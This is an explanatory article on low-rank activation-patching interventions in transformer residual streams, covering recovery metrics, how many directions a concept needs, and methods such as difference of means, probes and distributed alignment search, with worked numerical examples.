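# Low-rank interventions on the residual stream of language models: how many directions a concept needs

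## What is a low-rank intervention on the residual stream?

A low-rank intervention on the residual stream is an experiment in which a researcher runs a language model on a text, changes its internal state (the residual stream) along only a few directions, and records how its next-word prediction changes. The internal state is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and the aim is to learn how much of it a single concept takes up. The concept might be whether a noun is singular or plural, or which of two numbers is larger. If copying the values along one or two directions from a run on a different text changes the prediction as a change of concept should, then those directions are enough to control the concept at that place in the model.

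### The residual stream and a sentence pair

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this in terms of the residual stream: each token position has one running vector of $d$ numbers, and every layer adds its output to it. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out normalisation, a layer makes two additions:

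$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention (Attn) takes a weighted sum over position $i$ and the positions before it, and is the only step that moves information from one position to another. The feed-forward network (FFN) works on each position separately. The vector at the last position after the last layer is called the readout. An unembedding matrix turns it into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The width $d$ is 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Some newer designs don't use a single stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) covers a model that keeps several streams side by side and learns how to mix them.

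Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, use this sentence pair:

- The author near the senators ⇒ is
- The authors near the senators ⇒ are

The two beginnings differ only in whether the subject, "author", is singular or plural. To continue both correctly, a model has to carry this information past the plural "senators" to the position where it predicts the verb.

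A model represents the subject's number in a weak sense if a simple classifier can read it off the residual stream. This sense is weak because information is often decodable from a system that makes no causal use of it, as Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) point out in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They write down a small causal model of the task, here one in which a variable "number of the subject" determines the verb, and test whether changing some part of the network has the same effect on the output as changing that variable. By this standard, a part of the state represents the number if setting it to the value it takes when the subject is "authors" makes the model continue "The author near the senators" with "are".

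The result of an intervention can also show which variable a state encodes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers, and copied states from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10. Where copying had an effect, the answer changed from 10 to 3. The states therefore encoded the position of the larger number (first rather than second). If they had encoded its value, the model would have answered 60.

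### The patch

The experiment described in *PatchLens* (2026) uses two texts and three runs. The source run processes "The authors near the senators", and the researcher stores its states. The base run processes "The author near the senators". The third run repeats the base run, but the researcher overwrites the state at one chosen site with values from the source run. A site is a layer and a token position, or a set of such positions. Replacing the entire residual vector at a site is a whole-state patch. The names of the runs vary across papers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one, while Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the terms source and destination.

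A subspace patch replaces only part of the vector:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors of the base run and the source run at the site, each with $d$ numbers. $P$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, where $k$ is the rank of the patch. Its columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. Multiplying $h_s - h_b$ by $P^{\top}$ gives $k$ numbers, which are the difference between the runs along each of the $k$ directions. Multiplying those by $P$ gives a vector of $d$ numbers that lies in the subspace, and the patch adds this vector to $h_b$. The patch keeps the base run's values in the complement, which is all directions perpendicular to the subspace.

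Geiger and colleagues write the same operation as a rotation. They rotate the state into new coordinates, overwrite $k$ of them with the source run's values, and rotate back. In both versions only the subspace matters, because any other $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it give the same $PP^{\top}$. A rank-two result therefore identifies a plane but does not show which two directions within it are special. Some methods compute $P$ from the states alone, while others train it on the outcome of the patch.

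A case with $d = 3$ can be done by hand. Let

$$h_b = (1, 2, 0), \qquad h_s = (6, 2, 2), \qquad h_s - h_b = (5, 0, 2)$$

and let $P$ have the single column $p_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, whose length is one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The two runs differ along $p_1$ by $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.8 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2 = 3$. The step is therefore $3 \cdot p_1 = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$, and the patched state is $(2.8,\ 4.4,\ 0)$. Along $p_1$ this state has the value $0.6 \cdot 2.8 + 0.8 \cdot 4.4 = 5.2$, exactly what the source state has ($0.6 \cdot 6 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 5.2$).

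Adding the column $p_2 = (0, 0, 1)$, along which the runs differ by 2, changes the patched state to $(2.8,\ 4.4,\ 2)$. The last perpendicular direction is $p_3 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0)$, and the runs differ by 4 along it. Adding it moves the patched state by $(3.2,\ -2.4,\ 0)$ to $(6, 2, 2)$, which is the source state. For any $d$, if $P$ has $k = d$ perpendicular unit columns, $PP^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to $h_b + h_s - h_b = h_s$, the whole-state patch.

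The middle number is 2 in both runs, but the rank-one patch raised it to 4.4, and only $p_3$ brought it back to 2. A subspace patch can put the model into a state that neither text produces, even along a coordinate on which the two texts agree.

### Measuring the result

Two scores are in common use. Both start from the logit difference $z$, the logit of the source run's answer ("are") minus the logit of the base run's answer ("is"). It equals the logarithm of the odds of "are" over "is", because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. Recovery is the share of the gap between the runs that the patch closes:

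$$\text{recovery} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

A patch that leaves the logit difference unchanged scores 0, and one that moves it to its value in the source run scores 1. Most results fall in between, though the formula allows values outside this range. The denominator is the total effect, the change in $z$ from swapping the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, divide the mean effect over all pairs by the mean total effect, which keeps a pair with a tiny denominator from dominating the average.

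Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the changed variable calls for. In the running case that usually comes down to whether $z$ ends up above zero. Suppose a patch gives these results on two pairs (the numbers are invented):

| | $z$, base run | $z$, source run | $z$, patched | recovery | counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pair 1 | −4 | +4 | +0.4 | 0.55 | yes |
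| pair 2 | −4 | +4 | +4 | 1.00 | yes |

Interchange accuracy is 100%, although in pair 1 the patch closed barely half the gap. Had pair 1 ended at −0.4, its recovery would have been only slightly lower, at 0.45, but accuracy would have dropped to 50%. Small changes in $z$ affect accuracy strongly when $z$ is near zero and hardly at all elsewhere. At the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 combinations of task and model in which a patch along one learned direction moved $z$ further than the total effect. In 317 of them, that patch and the whole-state patch both got every test pair right, so their accuracy was the same.

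Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it also detects components that push against the right answer, which a plain probability can miss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a logit-difference measure as its main score and also reports interchange accuracy. Interchange accuracy directly measures how often the behaviour changed, and it works for tasks with many possible answers, where a logit difference compares the right answer with only one alternative. But an interchange accuracy of 95% at rank one does not show whether the direction restores half of the effect or all of it.

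Whichever score a paper uses, the two logits must be chosen to fit the variable. Hindupur and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the smaller and the larger number in the base prompt, because the smaller number is the expected answer when the position is swapped. A score based on the logit of 60 would have missed the effect.

### Patching, retention and removal

"These $k$ directions carry the concept" can rest on any of three experiments, and papers do not always keep them apart. The patch from another run is the one described so far. Kean and Boix-Adsera use the other two, retention and removal, which need no source run. With $\mu$ for the model's average state over a neutral collection of text, and $P$ as before:

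$$\text{retention:}\quad h \mapsto \mu + PP^{\top}(h - \mu) \qquad\qquad \text{removal:}\quad h \mapsto \mu + (I - PP^{\top})(h - \mu)$$

Retention keeps what the current text contributes inside the subspace and sets everything else to the average. Removal does the reverse. For the running pair, the patch tests whether giving these directions their "authors" value makes the model write "are". Retention tests whether the model can still choose correctly between "is" and "are" when only these directions carry information about the text at that layer, and removal tests whether it can do so without that information.

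The three experiments can give different answers because they leave different things in place. A patch changes only what differs between two texts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version shows where the model stores the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Everything the two prompts share stays intact in the complement. In the running example, this includes the fact that a verb comes next. Retention removes this information too unless the subspace contains it, and Kean and Boix-Adsera apply retention at every token position at once. A retained subspace has to supply everything the task still needs from that layer, so a rank from a retention experiment is not comparable with a rank from a patch, even for what looks like the same concept.

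Removal has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a subspace the model uses. If the model keeps the number in two places and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, even though the model was using it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that compensate when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing a subspace therefore gives good evidence that the behaviour depended on it if the behaviour breaks, but much weaker evidence against dependence if the behaviour survives.

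A single subspace can pass both the retention and removal tests. Kean and Boix-Adsera report two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B for judging whether short arguments are valid. Keeping only those two directions left accuracy close to normal, and removing them reduced it to about chance.

A patch also has a direction, from source to base, and reversing it can change the result. If an output needs two activations, copying only one of them from a working run into a broken run doesn't restore the output, but copying one from the broken run into the working run disrupts it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it. In pairs like "author" and "authors", neither run is broken, and researchers can test both directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this for their sentiment task, using 50 pairs and the same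 50 with base and source swapped.

### Complete and partial sites

How much any patch can achieve depends on the site. For example, a whole-state patch at the noun in an early layer replaces the vector for "author" with the vector for "authors". But attention may already have copied the singular to the positions of "near", "the" and "senators", which still hold their base values. Later layers draw on those positions too, so the patched run mixes information from both sentences, and its recovery can be well below 1.

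Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a short film review in which an adjective ("sweet") and a verb ("cherished") both express the opinion. The source review replaces both with negative words. At layer 2, a whole-state patch on either word alone moved the answer about half as far as a patch on the whole layer, because the other word still expressed the base run's opinion. By layer 10, the same patch on the verb accounted for only 0.09 of the total effect, because the network had been moving the sentiment from the two words towards the last position.

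Replacing all positions of one layer at once leaves nothing from the base text, so the layers above compute what they computed in the source run, and recovery is exactly 1. This is because the residual stream is, as Arora and colleagues note, a bottleneck. Anything from the input that affects the output has to pass through every layer's stream at some position. The readout has the same property, although it is a single vector, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these two kinds of site complete. A whole-layer site is complete only if the base and source texts have the same number of tokens, in matching positions, and each layer reads only the output of the layer before.

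A single position below the readout is in general a partial site, and most published maps of where a model keeps a concept patch one position at a time. There, the whole-state patch has to be measured, because no theorem fixes its value. It need not even stay below 1. In Pythia-410m, a small model from 2023, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole state at both the adjective and the verb and recovered 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The mixture of two reviews moved the answer further than the complete source review did. (Among the seven models they tested this way, it was the only one to go above 100%.)

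A rank-one patch that recovers 0.45 at some position might therefore be missing half of the variable, or it might have captured nearly all that the position holds. Comparing it with a whole-state patch at the same site distinguishes the two cases. If the whole-state patch recovers 0.5, the single direction accounts for 90% of the effect that patching there can recover.

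## What limits the number of directions before any experiment is run?

For a single pair of texts, a rank-one patch can always do everything the whole-state patch does. Take the one column of $P$ to be the difference between the two states, scaled to length one:

$$p = \frac{h_s - h_b}{\lVert h_s - h_b \rVert}, \qquad pp^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = h_s - h_b$$

The patched state is then $h_s$ itself. In the three-number example above, a patch along $p = (5, 0, 2)/\sqrt{29}$ produces the source state exactly, whereas patching along the columns $p_1$ and $p_2$ together did not.

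One direction suffices for any single pair of texts, at every site of every model. If the source text differed from the base text in subject, tense and language, one direction would carry all three changes at once. A one-direction intervention that works on one pair is therefore no evidence about any concept.

### Many pairs, one subspace

The number of directions becomes informative when many pairs must share a subspace. A single direction can reproduce the whole-state patch for both "author"/"authors" and "key"/"keys" only if the two pairs' differences are parallel, or if what distinguishes those differences has no effect on later layers.

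The number of text pairs limits how many directions are needed, whatever the concept. $N$ pairs have $N$ difference vectors, which span at most $N$ directions, and a $P$ that spans them reproduces all $N$ whole-state patches exactly. With 50 pairs, 50 directions are enough in a model of width 4,096, even if the researcher paired the texts at random.

The maximum number of directions is often lower than the number of pairs. Swapping base and source adds no direction, because it only flips the sign of the difference. Pairing text A with text C also adds none if A is already paired with B and B with C, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. So $n$ texts give $n(n-1)/2$ pairs but at most $n-1$ directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ran 294 weekday patches on 49 prompts such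 as "Two days from Monday is". At any one token position, 48 directions would be enough to reproduce every whole-state patch in that set.

Testing whether a subspace has captured something general requires held-out pairs made from new texts, not new combinations of the old ones. If the difference vectors pointed in unrelated random directions, a 50-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would capture on average 50/4,096, or about 1.2%, of a new vector's squared length. The subspace captures far more if the pairs encode the concept in shared directions, and the patch can then work on new pairs.

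### A variable with $v$ values

A second ceiling comes from the variable itself. Suppose it has $v$ values, and each value $j$ contributes its own mean vector $\mu_j$ to the state, on top of a remainder that doesn't depend on the value. For a base and a source text with the same remainder, the remainder cancels:

$$h_s - h_b = \mu_j - \mu_i = (\mu_j - \mu_1) - (\mu_i - \mu_1)$$

Every such difference is a linear combination of the $v-1$ vectors $\mu_2 - \mu_1, \dots, \mu_v - \mu_1$, so $v-1$ directions are enough for all pairs, regardless of the model's width. Grammatical number (singular or plural) needs at most one direction, and the day of the week needs at most six.

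A variable uses all $v-1$ directions if its means form a simplex, the shape in which all $v$ points are equally far apart (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four). There are theoretical reasons to expect this shape in some places. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes 2020 work in which a classification network's categories converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer, and later work that found a similar structure for next-token prediction. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises findings that the members of a categorical concept in a language model typically form a simplex too.

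In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested something close to the assumption of a common remainder in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days, which gave seven versions of each excerpt. The seven days lie roughly on a circle in a plane of the residual stream. Within that plane, states for the same day scattered across excerpts by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the influence of context was thus a shift common to all seven days, which cancels when base and source share their context.

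The context shift doesn't cancel when the contexts differ. For two unrelated contexts, the shifts would differ by roughly $0.65 \cdot \sqrt{2} \approx 0.92$ radii, about the distance between neighbouring days (0.90). Patching the weekday plane between two unrelated sentences can therefore introduce a context difference as large as a one-day change.

The bound of $v-1$ directions for a variable with $v$ values fails if the same change of value moves the state in different directions in different contexts. If plural subjects shift the state along one direction in statements and along a perpendicular one in questions, this two-valued variable needs two directions instead of one. With $c$ kinds of context, the limit rises to $c(v-1)$.

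It also fails if the model represents a different variable from the one the researcher assumes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds the numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converts 14 to February. Patching from month questions into plain addition problems revealed the intermediate sum. Two month questions with the same answer, March, but with sums of 3 and 15, made the model output different numbers.

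The weekday version of the task has seven possible answers, which gives a limit of six directions. But with Monday as 1 and offsets of up to fourteen days, the sum runs from 2 to 21, so it has 20 possible values and a limit of 19 directions. Feucht and colleagues searched for weekday subspaces with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns the subspace by gradient descent so that patching it gives the desired output. They tried one to eight directions and got the best accuracy with eight. Six may still have been enough, since they reported the best-scoring rank, which was usually the largest one they tried. But a result above $v-1$ is a reason to ask whether the model represents something with more than $v$ values.

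### Circles and helices

A variable can also use far fewer than $v-1$ directions. The standard example is the days of the week, which can be placed at equal angles on a unit circle, starting with Sunday at $(1, 0)$. If the base text is about Sunday and the source text is about Tuesday, at $(-0.22,\ 0.97)$, copying only the first coordinate gives the state $(-0.22,\ 0)$.

| day | first coordinate | second coordinate | distance from $(-0.22,\ 0)$ |
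|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Monday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Tuesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wednesday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0.81 |
| Friday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| Saturday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1.15 |

If later layers pick the nearest day, Wednesday and Thursday are tied for nearest, and Tuesday is no closer than Friday. Copying only the second coordinate gives $(1,\ 0.97)$, which is nearest to Monday. Copying both coordinates gives Tuesday.

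The single-pair argument still holds here: a patch along the line from Sunday to Tuesday reaches Tuesday exactly. But when the target is Saturday, patching Sunday along that same direction only moves the state to $(1.15,\ -0.12)$, which is still closest to Sunday. The seven days form 21 pairs, and the lines between them fall into seven groups of three parallel lines. Any one direction therefore reproduces at most three pairs exactly, while two directions reproduce all 21.

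The circle has one degree of freedom, because the angle alone specifies a point on it, but it spans two directions, because no single line contains it. A subspace patch depends on the span. A rank of two is therefore compatible with one underlying quantity, and it doesn't mean that the model has split the weekday into two simpler concepts. The seven means can span anywhere from one direction to the six of a simplex, depending on how they are arranged. The means in a real model need not lie exactly in a plane or at equal angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days.

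Earlier experiments had shown that such a circle can affect the output. In Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), Engels and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the state at the weekday's token to its five directions of greatest variance, then fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle. They set the state to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers this had almost the same effect as patching the whole state. It usually had more effect than copying all five PCA directions from the source run, possibly because only the circle experiment replaced the base run's values in the remaining directions with their averages.

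In an experiment that varied both the radius and the angle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The worked example still gives a tie when the answer is read from the angle, because $(-0.22,\ 0)$ lies at 180 degrees, halfway between Wednesday and Thursday.

Numbers span more directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the state at the token of a number $a$ as a combination of these functions:

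$$a, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The first function is a line, and each period $T$ adds a circle. With one circle the curve is an ordinary helix, and with four it is a generalised helix. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is even. The line uses one function and each of the four circles uses two, which makes nine. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the code spans at most eight directions, although it has only one degree of freedom, $a$. For the 100 numbers from 0 to 99, the $v-1$ bound would allow 99 directions.

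To test the fit, they replaced the state at the token of $a$ by the corresponding point on the helix and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. These are the results for GPT-J, a model from 2021, at the best layer for each method:

| task | whole state | helix | nine PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
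| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the whole state, more than the top nine PCA directions did. For multiplication by 1.5, it achieved only 66%, and the PCA directions did better. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use further structure for tasks other than addition. Feucht and colleagues later found more periods in Llama-3.1-8B. For the sum of two numbers, they recovered circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and by the same count these circles span 11 directions.

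### Three different counts

The gap between addition and multiplication shows that "the number of directions for a concept" can refer to three quantities:

- the directions in which the code varies, that is, the span of the differences between values;
- the directions that later layers read, that is, those along which a change in the state changes what they compute;
- the directions that an intervention needs to get the desired result.

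They can all differ. Suppose the task is to decide whether a day falls on the weekend. On the circle above, Saturday and Sunday lie furthest along the axis that points midway between them, at 0.90, while the next days, Monday and Friday, reach only 0.22. A later layer could do this by checking whether the coordinate on that axis exceeds 0.5. The code still varies in two directions, but the layer uses only one, so copying that one gives the right answer for every pair.

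An intervention never needs more directions than the smaller of the other two counts. If $P$ spans all the differences, it turns $h_b$ into $h_s$. If everything downstream depends on the state only through its coordinates along $r$ directions, copying those $r$ coordinates has the same downstream effect as replacing $h_b$ with $h_s$. An intervention can also need fewer directions than either count. For example, if a code varies along the first and second coordinates of the state and later layers depend only on the second and third, copying the second is enough. In practice, the second count usually depends on how small an effect one is willing to ignore, because a real network responds a little to changes in many directions.

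A successful patch doesn't show which of the first two kinds of direction was patched. In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state changes by $(1, 0)$, and the output depends on the sum of the two coordinates. A patch along $(1, 0)$, where the state varies, raises the output by 1. A patch along the diagonal, which the output reads, moves the state by $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and also raises the output by 1. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, changing the state by $(1, 0)$ would have no effect.

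Language models show this kind of mismatch. Feucht and colleagues found the weekday circle at the weekday's own token across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But the model combines day and offset at the last token in layer 18, and at that token they could not find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model computes the sum with the base-10 circles described above, not by rotating around the week. This is compatible with the earlier patching results, because the weekday circle can determine which day enters the calculation even if the model doesn't calculate with it. In the number-comparison task of Hindupur and colleagues, the numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison relies on a single direction for each number. Close to the output, where the model only has to choose between a few answers, the number of directions it reads can be small for any variable.

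### Superposition

A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a model of width 4,096 would have room for at most a few thousand concepts, even if each needed only one or two directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, which puts them within about one degree of a right angle.

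According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features than its state has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and only a few features are active in any one text. Engels and colleagues extend the hypothesis to features that occupy small subspaces, such as the circle representing the days of the week. If the hypothesis is right, a small rank per concept does not usefully limit how many concepts a model can hold.

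A small rank does not make the concepts separate. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a patch that moves the state by 3 along one also changes the coordinate along the other by 0.3. One such overlap may be harmless, but the overlaps add up when many features are active together, which is why the hypothesis requires that few be active at a time. Concepts can also be mixed because they change together in the text pairs. If every source text has both a plural subject and a past-tense verb, while every base text has neither, a single direction can carry both changes. Held-out pairs built the same way would not reveal the mixture. The researcher would need pairs in which number and tense vary independently.

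Weekday and time of day are two concepts whose directions have been measured at the same token. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's state towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the weekday circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested explicit clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane, with its main axis at 88 degrees to the plane. The small part inside the plane turned the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did. They then had the model predict an hour from prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size outside the plane, along the difference between "early" and "late",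 made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the step.

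## How are the directions found?

In the experiments on weekdays and numbers, the researchers had a shape in mind, a circle or a helix, and fitted directions to it. For most variables nobody knows the shape in advance, so the columns of $P$ have to come from a more general method. Tanyel and Ayvaz group these methods by whether they use the effect of the patch. A difference of means, principal components and a linear probe all come from stored states, and a researcher can compute them without running a single patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $P$ on what the model outputs after the patch. (The more common division into supervised and unsupervised methods puts the probe next to DAS, because both need labels.)

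### Methods that use only the states

A small example with invented numbers shows how these methods differ. Suppose the state at some site has two coordinates and depends on the number of the subject and on the topic of the text:

| | literature | sport |
|---|---|---|
| singular | (−2, −3) | (0, 3) |
| plural | (0, −3) | (2, 3) |

Going from singular to plural adds (2, 0), whatever the topic. Going from literature to sport adds (2, 6), whatever the number.

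The difference of class means is the average plural state, (1, 0), minus the average singular state, (−1, 0). Scaling this difference to length one gives the direction (1, 0).

PCA needs no labels. It finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the states vary along each one. Here the first component is (0.35, 0.94), close to the direction of the topic change, because topic moves the states further than number does.

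A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts "plural" if the sum is above a threshold. The weights, scaled to length one, are the direction. A least-squares probe on these four states gives (0.95, −0.32), which is perpendicular to the topic change.

A patch that changed only the number should add (2, 0) to a singular base state. This is what the three directions add, first for a pair that differs only in number, and then for a pair that also goes from literature to sport:

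| direction | number differs | number and topic differ |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| first principal component | (0.24, 0.65) | (2.43, 6.58) |
| probe | (1.80, −0.60) | (1.80, −0.60) |

The difference of means is exact for the first pair, but it moves the state twice as far as it should for the second, because topic also shifts the first coordinate and the patch copies that shift. The probe's step is the same for both pairs, but it includes −0.60 along the second coordinate, even though changing number does not affect that coordinate. Training a probe finds the direction from which number is easiest to read, which may differ from the direction in which number moves the state. A strong penalty on the size of the weights turns the probe's direction towards the difference of means.

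The principal component does badly on both pairs. PCA of states works when the variable is the main thing that varies across the texts, as in the weekday prompts of Engels and colleagues, where only the day and the offset changed. Otherwise a researcher can take the principal components of the differences $h_s - h_b$ over matched pairs, in which the shared topic has largely cancelled. But standard PCA first subtracts the average. If every pair goes from singular to plural, the average difference is the direction the researcher is looking for, and PCA removes it. Including each pair in both orders makes the average zero, so the subtraction removes nothing.

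### The covariance between states and labels

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, needed a subspace for a variable with many values. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as country and capital, followed by a query, and used 34 relations in all. They collected the states at the query token in a matrix $H$ with one row per prompt, and the target labels in a matrix $Y$, and computed

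$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^{\top} Y = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each entry of $C$ measures how one coordinate of the state varies with one column of labels. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $C$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the state along each direction covaries with the labels. The subspace consists of the first $r$ columns of $U$, where $r$ is the smallest number for which

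$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots} \ge 0.98$$

If the singular values were 10, 3 and 1, their squares would be 100, 9 and 1. The first direction would account for 91% of the total and the first two for 99%, so the cutoff would drop the third. Squaring makes weak directions count for very little, but the model's output might still depend on one of them.

With two equally frequent classes labelled +1 and −1, this method gives the difference of means, which is (1, 0) in the example above. With one label column per class and centred states, it gives the span of the differences between class means, with the directions ordered by strength. Tang and colleagues say that the leading directions of a linear probe's weights would give an equivalent subspace, but in general this holds only if the states vary equally in all directions. In the example they don't, and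 the probe pointed in a different direction. The theoretical part of the same paper includes the missing correction, which multiplies the state-label covariance by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix.

At layer 30, the cutoff kept 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions. $C$ can't have more nonzero singular values than $Y$ has columns, so the labels must have distinguished more than the 34 relations, perhaps by including the answers. Tang and colleagues call the concentration of the singular values purely correlational, and they tested the subspace afterwards by patching it. They had already used the model's output to help choose the layer, by patching the whole state at each layer. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, and the effect grew steeply after layer 21.

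The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state is the direction in which a small change to the state changes that difference most. It also depends on the output, but finding it still requires no patch.

### Distributed alignment search

DAS chooses the subspace based on the result of patching it. Researchers testing causal models on neural networks had previously looked for variables in groups of neurons, and Geiger and colleagues use a two-neuron network to show how that can fail. The network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the values of the two neurons add up to more than 1.8.

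In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Changing the first input to its source value should change the answer to "true". The base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28). Copying only the first neuron's value from the source state gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Copying the value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network therefore represents the first input along this direction rather than in either neuron alone.

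In a language model nobody knows the rotation, and DAS learns the relevant part of it:

1. Write down the causal model and use it to make training pairs. Each pair has a base text, a source text and a counterfactual answer, which is the causal model's answer for the base text when the variable takes its value from the source text.
2. Freeze the language model, choose a site and a rank $k$, and start with $k$ random perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of $P$.
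3. Run the subspace patch on a training pair with the current $P$.
4. Compute the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the counterfactual answer.
5. Calculate how this loss would change with each entry of $P$, and adjust $P$ a little to lower it. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs.
6. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs that played no part in training.

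Only $P$ changes during training. Cross-entropy stands in for interchange accuracy, which changes in jumps and therefore gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the first layer of a 16-neuron version, intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8 gave interchange accuracies of 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. Because DAS's result depends on the random starting vectors, they trained from three starts and reported the best. Their main tables give accuracy on the training pairs, and an appendix shows accuracy curves for unseen pairs.

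### Keeping the vectors perpendicular

After an ordinary gradient step, the columns of $P$ would not stay perpendicular or keep length one, so the patch would no longer copy the source run's values. If $P$ had a single column of length 2, for example, $PP^{\top}$ would add four times the correct change. Training could then increase the patch's effect just by making the column longer.

Geiger and colleagues use a PyTorch routine that builds an orthogonal matrix from freely adjustable numbers. One way to do this is to take a matrix $A$ with $A^{\top} = -A$ and compute its matrix exponential, $R = e^{A}$. Then

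$$R^{\top}R = e^{-A}e^{A} = I$$

so the columns of $R$ are perpendicular and of length one whatever numbers $A$ contains. In two dimensions $A$ has a single free number, the angle of the rotation. Training adjusts $A$, and $P$ consists of $k$ columns of $R$.

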